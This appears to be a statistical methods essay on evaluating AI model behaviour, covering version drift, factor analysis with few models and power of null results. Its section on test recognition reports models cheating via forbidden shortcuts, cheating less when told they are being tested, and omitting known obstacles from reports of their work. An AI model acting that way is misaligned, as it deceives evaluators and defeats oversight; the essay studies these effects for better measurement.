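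That power figure accounts only for noise between repeats. The eight repeats in each month form a cluster, so anything that affected the whole June session would have affected all eight of that month's repeats. An update might produce eight exact zeros, but so might a fault, such as the software no longer being able to read the evaluator's replies. Spreading each month's repeats over several days would have made a temporary fault a less likely explanation.

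*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a fixed version of a model in June 2026 and again in August. One component of the model's bias had halved, while another was unchanged. The model reasoned before answering on 59% of attempts in June and on 100% in the configuration recovered for the retest. The weights may well have been identical, since the policy that decides when to reason can change separately. The paper recommends recording the date of every test along with some reference behaviours, because a version name doesn't identify the serving software.

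A change in how often a model reasons before answering can greatly affect retest results. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked the same as those of a version trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, its behaviour changed steadily as the share grew. Below 90%, a retest with reasoning on would therefore have missed the change in the model's disposition. An overall score can also hide change. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average over seven dimensions of alignment didn't move, although self-interest and acceptance of oversight shifted clearly.

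As a control in all of these cases, a researcher can run an open model with fixed weights on their own hardware on both dates. If its scores move by more than the null test allows, something in the tasks, the scaffold or the scoring has changed. If only the hosted model's scores move, the change came from the provider.

### Successive versions in one table of scores

Zhao and colleagues publish scores on six factors for successive versions of many models, based on records of real agent runs. One factor is planfulness, which reflects how regularly a model states what it will do next. The scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all the models.

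| Earlier version | Later version | Planfulness, earlier | Planfulness, later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.97 | −0.96 | −1.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.19 | +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.19 | 1.98 | +1.79 |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | −2.65 | −1.62 | +1.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | −1.62 | 0.71 | +2.33 |
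| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.86 | +0.15 |

The two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ in planfulness by almost two standard deviations, with one well above the mean and the other well below it. A study that recorded only their shared name would have averaged the two and reported ordinary planfulness.

The size of a version-number increase doesn't indicate how much a model will change, and a predecessor's score appears to be a weak guide to its successor's. The table of scores includes 14 steps from one release to the next in the Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and general GPT-5 lines. Across these steps, the root-mean-square change in planfulness is about 1.15, compared with 1.41 for two models drawn at random from the whole table. This corresponds to a correlation of very roughly 0.34 between a version and its successor, though 14 steps in three lines are too few to estimate it precisely.

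Part of the change across versions follows a general trend. Newer models tend to score higher on planfulness (r = 0.42 with release date) and lower on the factor that Zhao and colleagues call responsible, which reflects polite and collaborative wording (r = −0.68). Release date is therefore associated with nearly half of the variance between models on the responsible factor, and a ranking that mixes models from 2024 and 2026 will partly reflect their age.

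A trend toward more planful models also complicates retesting, because the scores are relative to the other models in the sample. If newer, more planful models are added, an old model's score will fall even if it behaves exactly as before. For example, a model that states 5 plans per run scores 0 when the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. If later models raise the average to 6 with the same standard deviation, its score falls to −0.5. Keeping the original sample as a fixed reference group avoids this.

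Any of the changes in the table could be due to something other than the weights. Zhao and colleagues subtract the average effect of each task and scaffold, but not the model-by-task and model-by-scaffold effects. Those effects may differ between versions that ran on different benchmarks in different scaffolds.

### An accidental retest

The same table lists "claude-opus-4-5" and "claude-opus-4-5-20251101" as separate models. The names suggest that they are one model, recorded once without its release date, but this is only an inference. Zhao and colleagues say they merged different names for the same model, so they may have had a reason to keep these apart. If the two are the same, their scores amount to an unplanned retest.

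| Factor | Entry without a date | Entry with a date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | −0.69 | −0.03 | 0.66 |
| Deliberate | −0.17 | −0.61 | 0.44 |
| Talkative | 0.03 | −0.57 | 0.60 |
| Responsible | −0.48 | −0.16 | 0.32 |
| Energetic | −0.15 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Absolutist | 2.38 | −0.66 | 3.04 |

On the absolutist factor, which reflects words such as "never" and "always", one of the model's entries is among the highest in the table and the other is below average. Zhao and colleagues describe this factor as their smallest and least stable. The two entries may come from different benchmarks and scaffolds, so the gap of 3.04 could reflect those differences rather than chance. Either way, a user looking up this model's score would get opposite answers depending on which entry they found.

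The other five factors agree much better. Half the squared difference between two measurements of the same thing estimates the error variance of one measurement. This averages 0.16 over the five factors, and each score has a total variance of 1, so the implied reliability is 0.84. But with only five differences, a 95% interval for the reliability would run from about 0.05 to 0.94, even if the differences were independent. Leaving out the factor that disagreed most also biases the estimate upward.

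The pair gives a rough yardstick for the version changes. Two entries for one model differ by 0.66 in planfulness, so the steps from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 (0.06) and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol (0.15) would be impossible to distinguish from no change. The steps of 1.79, 1.93 and 2.33 are about three times as large as that difference, so they are more likely to include a real change in behaviour. Even these larger steps call for caution, because the absolutist scores suggest that a gap of three standard deviations can arise without any new version.

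### When a model recognises the test

A retest assumes that the test works the same way both times. This assumption can fail when the later model is better at recognising tests, because it may then behave differently than it would on a real job. The highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work and showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Reviewing these highlights in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores should therefore count as a decline.

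Two versions of a model can have the same measured cheating rate even though the newer one cheats more often when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose, as an invented example, that both versions cheat in 2% of the runs in which they recognise a test. The older one recognises the test 30% of the time and cheats in 10% of the other runs, so its measured rate is 7.6%. The newer one recognises the test 60% of the time. If its measured rate is also 7.6%, it must cheat in 16% of the runs in which it doesn't recognise a test. If it had kept the old rate of 10% in those runs, its measured rate would have fallen to 5.2% with no improvement in its behaviour on real work.

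*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured this effect in two successive versions of Claude Fable. The task tempted the model to take a forbidden shortcut, and some runs began with an added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
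| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer version's measured improvement doubles from 23 to 46 percentage points when the prompt includes the line mentioning a test. Even the 34% may be too low an estimate for real work, since the model may recognise some tests without being told. The experiment used a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result tentative. Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws.

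Measured recognition of tests doesn't always rise from one version to the next. The news site Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it was in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so the fall could reflect less recognition or less mention of it.

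Recognising a test also matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same when their output stated that they were being tested. In Kaplan's own experiments, answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted as much as answers to the rest. But those experiments used small open models, and the contrast between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests that the effect of recognition on behaviour can change with a single release.

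Researchers can check whether recognising a test affects a comparison of two versions by running both on the same tasks, with and without a statement that they are being tested. If the statement changes both versions' results by the same amount, the difference between them is probably safe to interpret. If it changes only one version's results, as it did with Fable 5.2, the study has measured a disposition together with the ability to recognise a test, and researchers need to use tasks that the model can't easily tell from real work.

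## How many models factor analysis needs

Enough runs, ratings and tasks will give a reliable score for one behaviour, such as how often a model checks its work. Many studies record dozens of behaviours and test whether a few traits underlie them, usually with factor analysis. This method looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together across subjects. Here the subjects are models, so a study with hundreds of thousands of runs can still have very few subjects.

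### From correlations to factors

Suppose a researcher gives each model six scores, averaged over many runs. Three scores measure how much the model checks: readings per block, tests run before submitting, and files reread. The other three measure how much it talks: words per message, status updates, and comments in code. In a very large invented population of models, the scores correlate as follows.

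| | Readings | Tests | Rereading | Words | Updates | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rereading | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Updates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Comments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Factor analysis assumes that each score is a weighted sum of a few shared latent variables, called factors, plus a part unique to that measure. The weights are called loadings. If the factors are uncorrelated and every score has a variance of 1, the correlation between two measures is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor.

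| Measure | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 | Communality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Tests | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Rereading | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Words | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Updates | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Comments | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

Readings and tests, for example, correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. A measure's communality is the share of its variance that the factors explain, or the sum of its squared loadings. The rest is noise plus any real variance that the other measures don't share. If the noise in different measures is independent, communality can't exceed reliability, so a measure based on too few runs or tasks will have low communality.

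The researcher names the factors, calling the first one "checking" after seeing which measures load on it. The loadings are not unique, because rotating the two factors together gives other sets that fit the correlations equally well. Software usually picks the rotation in which each measure loads mainly on one factor.

To say whether two analyses found the same factor, researchers compare the two sets of loadings with the congruence coefficient:

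congruence = sum of (a × b) / √(sum of a² × sum of b²)

Here a and b are a measure's loadings in the two analyses. If a second study found loadings of 0.7, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0.1 on the checking factor, its congruence with the first would be 0.98. The psychologist Ledyard Tucker rated values of 0.98 or more as excellent, 0.92 to 0.98 as good, 0.82 to 0.92 as borderline, 0.68 to 0.82 as poor and anything lower as terrible. A high congruence is easier to get than a high correlation, because congruence is calculated without first subtracting the average loading from each loading. A factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 has a congruence of 0.72 with one whose loadings are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

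### What chance does with few models

Researchers can only estimate the population's correlations from a sample of models. The table shows how uncertain an observed correlation of 0.5 is, assuming the models are independent of each other. The text below the table explains the last column.

| Models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.5 | Largest eigenvalue that noise produces with six measures (rough) |
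|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.32 to 0.89 | 3.5 |
| 25 | 0.13 to 0.75 | 2.2 |
| 80 | 0.31 to 0.65 | 1.6 |

With eight models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from moderately negative to very strongly positive. Having many measures adds to the problem because more pairs will correlate by chance. A set of 240 measures has 28,680 pairs, and if every true correlation were zero, about 1,400 of the pairs would still correlate beyond ±0.4 across 25 models. Factor analysis groups measures by their correlations, and some of these chance correlations will form clusters.

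Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, tries to allow for this when choosing how many factors to keep. It uses eigenvalues, which measure how much variance lies along each of several independent directions. The six standardised measures in the invented population have a total variance of 6 and eigenvalues of 1.98, 1.98, 0.59, 0.59, 0.43 and 0.43, so two directions account for two thirds of the variance. Parallel analysis generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the data. It keeps the first factor if the data's largest eigenvalue exceeds the largest from the random tables, then compares the second-largest eigenvalues in the same way, and stops at the first factor that fails.

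For large data tables, the largest eigenvalue that noise produces is roughly (1 + √(measures / subjects))², the formula used for the last column of the table. The population's eigenvalues of 1.98 are clearly above this noise level with 80 models but not with 25, so parallel analysis of 25 models could easily miss a real factor. With eight models, it has little chance of finding either factor.

### Why no fixed ratio works

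Textbooks used to give rules for sample size in factor analysis, but the rules had little evidence behind them. *Sample Size in Factor Analysis* (MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues, 1999) lists recommended minimums of 100, 200 and 250 subjects, and recommended ratios of subjects to measures from 3 to 10. Factor analyses of AI models nearly always include too few models to meet any of these rules. But when earlier researchers drew small samples from large sets of questionnaire data, 48 people were enough to recover the factors of a 16-scale personality test, and 112 were enough for one with 90 items, a ratio of only 1.2.

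MacCallum and colleagues explain why the required number varies so much. In the population, the unique parts of different measures are uncorrelated with each other and with the factors. In a sample they correlate slightly by chance, and factor analysis treats some of this correlation as shared structure. This hardly matters when communalities are high, because the unique parts are small. When communalities are low, the unique parts make up most of each score, so a large sample is needed to keep their chance correlations small.

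Two measures of one factor with equal loadings illustrate the size of this effect, since their true correlation equals their communality. The standard error of a correlation r across N models is about (1 − r²) / √(N − 1). With 25 models, the standard error is 0.07 for a communality of 0.8 and 0.19 for a communality of 0.3. Reaching the same relative precision in the second case would take about 1,100 models.

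The number of measures per factor matters too. MacCallum and colleagues tested these predictions on 3,600 simulated samples of 60 to 400 subjects, with 10 or 20 measures and three or seven factors. Small samples recovered the factors almost as well as large ones when communalities were between 0.6 and 0.8, but much less well when communalities were between 0.2 and 0.4, especially if each factor had few measures.

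*Exploratory Factor Analysis in Behavior Genetics Research* (Preacher and MacCallum, 2002) reports the simulations that come closest to the situation of AI models. It considers animal studies whose subjects are inbred strains. Such a study may have fewer than 30 strains, but each strain's score is an average over many animals, much as a model's score is an average over many runs. Preacher and MacCallum simulated samples of 10 to 50 subjects, with communalities of about 0.8 to 0.9 and two or four factors. Factor recovery was good in most conditions but fell sharply below about 20 subjects. It was clearly better with two factors than with four, so they advise researchers with small samples to expect as few factors as possible.

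A 2009 simulation study by De Winter, Dodou and Wieringa similarly found that factor analysis can work with samples well below 50 if loadings are high, factors are few and measures are many. De Winter and Dodou (2019) released the study's files in *Supplementary materials for the article*.

So 25 models could, in principle, be enough for two or three strong factors. But two assumptions behind these results are hard to meet. One is that the number of factors is known. MacCallum and colleagues and Preacher and MacCallum all gave the software the correct number, but a researcher usually has to find it from the same small sample. Statistical tests are of limited help with this. In *Power as a function of communality in factor analysis* (2013, first printed in 1981), Schönemann replied to a report that a standard test of how well a factor model fits had considerable power with only 10 subjects.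 The communalities in that report were far higher than those in 20 years of published factor analyses. At more realistic communalities, the test with 30 subjects rejected a wrong model hardly more often than it would reject a correct one, and its power was still poor with 100.

The simulations also drew every subject independently from one population. Averaging each score over many different tasks can give behavioural measures of AI agents high communalities, because it removes most of the model-by-task effect, but it does not make the models independent.

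### 375 rows, 25 models

Contreras used factor analysis to reduce 240 self-report statements to five scales. The main analysis used the first 15 of 30 runs for each of the 25 models, with one row per run, for a total of 375 rows. Contreras weighted each row by 1/15 so that every model counted once, and reported an effective sample size of 25. This weighting avoids the error of claiming 375 subjects, but repeated runs can still cause less obvious errors.

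Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors. Contreras had planned in advance to follow that result, but instead compared solutions with five to nine factors and kept five. The additional factors had at most three statements with high loadings and were hard to interpret. Keeping five may have been sensible, but the data did not determine the number. On the other 15 runs, one common index of overall fit was 0.65 or lower, well below the minimum of 0.90 set in advance.

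Contreras attributes the surplus factors to quirks of method, such as shared wording, but the repeated runs may be a better explanation. By the rough formula, the largest eigenvalue from noise is about 3.2 in a table with 240 columns and 375 independent rows, but about 17 in one with 25 rows. If 25 models chose their answers at random and then repeated them on every run, the data would contain no factors. The models could still differ in up to 24 independent directions, so the total variance of 240 would give 24 eigenvalues averaging 10. Nearly all of them would pass a test designed for 375 independent rows.

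These models, whose traits are random but stable across runs, would also pass the main replication checks. Contreras compared factors from the two halves of the runs and found congruences of 0.957 to 0.976. Replacing each model's first 15 runs with their average and repeating the analysis gave congruences of at least 0.990 with the original. Both comparisons use the same models, and the second also reuses the same runs. If the bold models in this set are terse only by chance, they will still be terse in every batch of runs. The high congruences therefore show that run noise did not distort the factors, but not that 25 other models would yield the same ones.

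The scales' high alphas have a similar weakness. Contreras kept 100 of the 240 statements because they loaded strongly on one factor in these 25 models, which guarantees that the kept statements correlate in these models. Recalculating alpha from the second half of the runs changed almost nothing, as expected, because those runs used the same models. The share of variance explained is also weak evidence for the factors. In a table of random numbers with 25 rows and 240 columns, the five largest directions account for about 30% of the variance. Contreras's five factors explain 31.2%, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the total variance in Contreras's data includes variation between runs.

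There is better evidence that the factors are not all accidental. Contreras wrote 20 statements for each of 12 themes, and statements on the same theme tended to fall in the same factor. Six of the 16 guardedness statements come from the theme of refusing requests, where a random choice would include one or two. Five of the 10 boldness statements come from the theme of creativity, where a random choice would include about one. Models that endorse one statement about refusing evidently tend to endorse others. This supports some of the factors, but does little to show whether there are five or exactly which statements belong in each.

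Contreras also removed each of the 17 developers in turn and repeated the analysis. In 13 cases every factor kept a congruence above 0.9 with the full result. The table shows the other four.

| Developer left out | Models removed | Factor most affected | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | Verbosity | 0.611 |
| Anthropic | 3 | Guardedness | 0.806 |
| Google | 3 | Boldness | 0.839 |
| Moonshot AI | 1 | Boldness | 0.867 |

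A value of 0.611 is terrible on Tucker's scale, and a single model may be largely responsible. GPT-5.4 Nano's verbosity score is 3.7 standard deviations below the average, while the next lowest is 1.5 below. GPT-5.4 Nano therefore accounts for about 58% of the variance in that score, so the factor may mostly separate it from the other 24 models. Contreras does not claim that the five factors would hold in a different set of models.

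The test that removes developers is also lenient, because each repeat keeps at least 21 of the 25 models and Contreras rotated its factors to match those from the full analysis before comparing them. A stricter test would derive the factors from one group of developers and look for them in another. With 25 models, that would leave about a dozen in each group, below the point where factor recovery fell sharply in Preacher and MacCallum's simulations.

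### Related models

Models from one developer tend to share training data, methods and ideas about how an assistant should behave. They form a cluster of related observations, like repeated runs of one task, so the same design effect applies. Zhao and colleagues found six factors in a sample of roughly 80 models from about 11 developers, or about 7.3 models per developer. If models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 6.3 × 0.5, or about 4.1, and the 80 models provide about as much information as 19 independent ones.

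The 25 models in Contreras's study come from 17 developers, 13 of which supplied one model each. On the same assumption, and allowing for the unequal numbers of models per developer, they are equivalent to about 16 independent models. The study with more than three times as many models would have only a slightly larger effective sample.

The figure of 19 applies to an average, such as the mean level of caution. Relatedness among models affects the correlation between two measures less, because it distorts the correlation only when it affects both measures. For two truly unrelated measures, the effective sample size depends on the product of their within-developer correlations, here 0.25, so the 80 models are equivalent to about 31 independent ones. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then have an interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.73, instead of the 0.31 to 0.65 expected with 80 independent models.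 The assumed within-developer correlation of 0.5 is a guess. Replacing it with 0.34, the rough correlation between the planfulness of one version and the next, would make the 80 models equivalent to about 26 independent ones for an average.

Models from different developers can also be related, because two companies may fine-tune the same open model, or one may train on the outputs of another's. Adding more versions from developers already in the sample is the easiest way to enlarge it, but adds the least independent information. If models from the same developer correlate at 0.5, even an unlimited number of models from 11 developers would give an average no more precise than one from 22 independent models.

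### Which models the sample stands for

Participants in a psychology study represent a larger population of people, but it is less clear what population 25 models represent. Contreras chose models available in early 2026 to cover several countries, sizes and designs. A claim about "language models" could refer to the models available then, to those that developers will release next year, or to any model that current methods could produce. If it refers to the models available then, 25 may be a sizeable share of the population, and sampling error would matter less. But the factors would then describe only that set of models and might not apply to later ones.

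The choice of models also changes the correlations. Suppose two measures correlate at 0.5 across all models. If a study includes only leading models, and their spread on one measure is half as wide, the correlation falls to about 0.28. A factor can therefore weaken or vanish in a narrow sample even if the relationship between the behaviours hasn't changed.

Mixing different kinds of models can produce a factor that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose checking and planning are unrelated among older models and unrelated among newer ones, but the newer models score two within-group standard deviations higher on both. In a sample with equal numbers of each, checking and planning will correlate at 0.5. A researcher may call the resulting factor conscientiousness, even though it reflects only release date.

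Model size could do the same. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this for ability, using the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each task's score from the model's number of parameters, and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 (62% of the variance) to 9.34 (49%). Parallel analysis suggested five factors before the adjustment and six after it.

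Kearns argues that the general ability factor reported in earlier studies is a stand-in for size. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. In Kearns's preferred model, which includes size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But that model also stretches the scores so that gains near the top and bottom of the scale count for more. When Kearns stretched the scores and left size out, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the dominant factor broke up almost entirely because of the stretching. The simpler comparison of correlations is better evidence, and it suggests that size explains some, but not most, of the general factor.

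The sample of 4,395 provides less independent evidence than its size suggests, because many entries on such leaderboards are fine-tuned copies or blends of a few open models. The study still shows how to check whether a behavioural factor merely reflects model size. If checking and planning correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.6 with size, their correlation among models of equal size is (0.5 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.22. Researchers can make the same adjustment for release date, general ability or length of output. Companies often keep the size of their leading models secret, so researchers studying traits may have to adjust for general ability instead.

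Adjusting for model size can also remove too much. If larger models check more because they are more careful, subtracting the effect of size also removes some of the difference in carefulness. Reporting the factors with and without the adjustment shows readers how much the results depend on it.

### Making subjects out of three models

Independent models are scarce, but researchers can easily make many altered copies of one model. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3.5-9B, the same model before its training as an assistant, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They pushed each of the three models towards 24 traits, one at a time, including narcissism, cooperation and risk-taking. They used up to four methods per model: an instruction, eight worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers,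 and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. A model judge then scored every altered copy on every trait.

For the factor analysis, Hunter and colleagues kept 19 traits and only the copies in which the push had worked, which left 89, 75 and 73 copies of the three models. Parallel analysis supported four factors for Nemotron and three for the other two models, but they used three for all of them. The first factor combines narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking and power-seeking. The second contrasts agreeableness and care for the user with punitiveness, and the third combines honesty, humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

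The congruence between each model's factors and the consensus of the other two was at least 0.92. When the scores were shuffled to estimate what chance would give, 5% of the results reached 0.58 or more. This chance baseline, which many studies omit, makes the 0.92 much easier to interpret.

This is a stronger replication than new runs of the same models could provide, since the factors reappeared in different weights. It is still limited, because two of the three models are close relatives, and all three were trained on the same examples and had the same judge. If the examples of narcissism also happened to sound power-hungry, all three models would learn the two traits together. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of the examples from properties of the models.

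The factors also depend on how the researchers altered the models. When they analysed only the copies they had fine-tuned towards a trait, 14 to 18 per model, parallel analysis supported one or two factors. The smaller sample could explain this, but the methods also differed in their side effects. Across pairs of traits, the side effects of fine-tuning correlated at 0.58 with those of an instruction and at 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning.

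More importantly, these copies show which traits change together when someone pushes one model in a chosen direction, whereas released models differ because of everything their developers did differently. The two patterns need not match. For example, pushing any given model to be more careful might make it write more, even if the developers with the most careful models prefer short answers. The correlation between carefulness and length would then be positive among the copies and negative among released models. The 237 copies are a good sample of what these techniques do to three models, but they amount to a sample of only three for studying how released models differ.

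The copies do have an advantage over released models, because the researchers know which trait they targeted in each one. If two traits shared one latent variable, and training acted through it, training either trait should change the other. Fine-tuning for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 standard deviations, but fine-tuning for narcissism barely changed honesty and humility (−0.08). Such asymmetry was common under fine-tuning, where the effect of training one trait on a second had a correlation of only 0.18 with the reverse effect, compared with 0.56 under reinforcement learning. The three factors summarise how the traits moved together, but at least under fine-tuning, the traits do not behave like measurements of three underlying quantities.

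## What a study of a given size can detect or rule out

Before counting factors, a researcher can ask whether models rank in roughly the same order from one task to the next. If a study finds no sign of a consistent order, the trait may be absent, or the study may have been too small to detect it. Which conclusion is reasonable depends largely on the number of models and tasks, and a researcher can calculate this before starting any runs.

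### When finding nothing means something

A statistically nonsignificant result is compatible with no effect but may also be compatible with a large one. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* describes a psychology experiment in which people's learning correlated at 0.42 with their awareness of what they had learned. The correlation was not significant, so it seemed to support the view that the learning was unconscious. Yet 0.42 is higher than most correlations in the dispute over human traits.

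Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect is common even in projects that check other people's work. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) re-examined 15 findings of "no effect" that a large cancer biology project had tried to replicate. The project counted 11 of them as replicated because neither the original result nor the repeat was significant. By that standard, anyone can replicate a null result by running a very small study. When Pawel and colleagues required both studies to provide positive evidence that the effect was absent, only 4 of the 15 findings passed one test and 1 passed another.

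Evidence of absence requires deciding how small an effect must be to no longer matter. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients with back pain start to feel slightly better when their rating falls by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. A treatment that reliably achieves less than that is of little use to them. For a trait, researchers would choose the lowest useful cross-task correlation before seeing any data.

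An equivalence test can then show whether the data exclude effects of that size or larger. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the procedure for correlations and other measures. The researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval and declares the effect negligible if the whole interval lies inside the chosen limits. The interval is 90% so that each end has a 5% error rate. For a trait, only the upper end matters, since nobody expects the order of models to reverse from task to task.

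A confidence bound is more informative than a pass or fail result because it shows the largest effect the data still allow, which readers can compare with their own limit. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) gives such a bound for a test of what language models can report about their own computation. With more than 11,000 paired trials, the test would have found a significant difference from chance even if the effect were far too small to matter, so the bound was more useful than the significance result.

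A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the data if there is no effect by their probability if there is one. By convention, a ratio above 3 is substantial evidence of no effect, a ratio above 10 is strong evidence, and a ratio near 1 favours neither hypothesis. The ratio depends on what size of effect the researcher assumes under the alternative hypothesis. *How to quantify the evidence for the absence of a correlation* (Wagenmakers, Verhagen and Ly, 2015) shows how to vary that assumption.

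### One study worked through

Suppose the lowest cross-task correlation that matters is 0.3, the level at which Zhao and colleagues accept a candidate trait, and each model has one score per task, with a reliability of 0.6. By the attenuation formula, noise lowers the expected correlation between two tasks to 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18.

The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each task. Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, describe the same layout for patients and raters. The test for a model effect compares two estimates of variance:

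F = model mean square / error mean square

The model mean square is the variance of the models' averages, multiplied by the number of tasks. The error mean square is the variance that remains after subtracting each model's average and each task's average. If models differ only task by task, the two estimates should be about equal and F should be close to 1. If every task has the same variance, F depends only on the number of tasks, k, and the average correlation between pairs of tasks, r:

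F = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / (1 − r)

With 8 models and 4 tasks, the model mean square has 8 − 1 = 7 degrees of freedom, and the error mean square has 7 × 3 = 21. Without a model effect, F exceeds 2.49 only 5% of the time, so 2.49 is the threshold for significance. Solving the formula for r gives a minimum observed correlation of 0.27. The expected value is only 0.18, which is a bad sign for the study's power.

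Power is the probability that F passes 2.49 when the trait exists. In that case, according to *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* (Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues, 2024), F follows its usual distribution multiplied by (1 + (k − 1) × 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), which here is 1.54 / 0.82, or 1.88. F therefore passes 2.49 whenever an ordinary F value passes 2.49 / 1.88, or 1.32, which happens 29% of the time.

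This study would miss the trait seven times in ten. In about one case in five, the average correlation would be zero or negative. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation* that a negative value is an unlucky estimate, which is more likely with few subjects. When the study does detect the trait, it overestimates the correlation, because the observed correlation must be at least one and a half times the expected one to reach significance.

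The same distribution gives the upper bound. If the estimated correlation is exactly zero, F equals 1. An ordinary F value with these degrees of freedom falls below 0.225 only 2.5% of the time, so the multiplier could be as large as 1 / 0.225, or 4.45. That corresponds to a correlation of (4.45 − 1) / (4.45 + 3), or 0.46.

The table repeats these calculations for larger studies. Its correlations are all between noisy scores, so dividing them by 0.6 gives the true correlations. The last column uses the equivalence test.

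| Models | Tasks | Lowest correlation that is significant | Power to detect 0.18 | Largest correlation still possible if the estimate is zero | Chance of ruling out 0.18 if there is no trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 12 | 0.02 | above 0.99 | 0.03 | above 0.99 |

In the smallest study, an observed correlation of exactly zero is compatible with a true correlation of 0.77. The Bayes factor for that result, comparing no correlation with a correlation of 0.18, is only 1.6.

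The two middle designs are borderline. If the estimate is zero, the 95% interval reaches 0.21, which includes 0.18. The equivalence test uses the 90% interval, which reaches only 0.17 for 25 models and 4 tasks and 0.16 for 8 models and 12 tasks, so it narrowly rules out the trait. An estimate of 0.01 would reverse that result in either design. The Bayes factors for an estimate of zero are about 5 and 7, which is moderate evidence against the trait.

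A study's power to detect a trait differs from its chance of ruling one out, so a plan should state both. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which works out how many test items it takes to certify that a compressed model performs like the original, warns against reporting the sample size for one as the sample size for the other. It also notes that calculations for ruling out a difference assume the true difference is exactly zero. If models have a weak trait, with an observed correlation of, say, 0.05, ruling out a correlation of 0.18 takes more data than the table indicates.

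In a very large study, even a tiny correlation can be statistically significant, such as an observed correlation of 0.03 with 80 models and 12 tasks. Such a study can test the more demanding claim that the correlation exceeds some minimum. *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient* (Mondal, Cassese and colleagues, 2025) develops this kind of test for agreement between raters. If the minimum is 0.10 and the population value is 0.18, the power is only about 0.85, even with 80 models.

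### Weak and strong null results in practice

*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) tested whether a "capability realization gap", meant to show how far a model's basic abilities carry over to agent work, is consistent across two separate sets of tasks. For monitoring progress, the correlation between the two sets was 0.80, with an interval from 0.40 to 0.91. For recovery, it was 0.011, with an interval from −0.44 to 0.48, and the median across 20 other ways of dividing the tasks was 0.20. Because the interval is so wide, the recovery result is weak evidence of either stability or instability.

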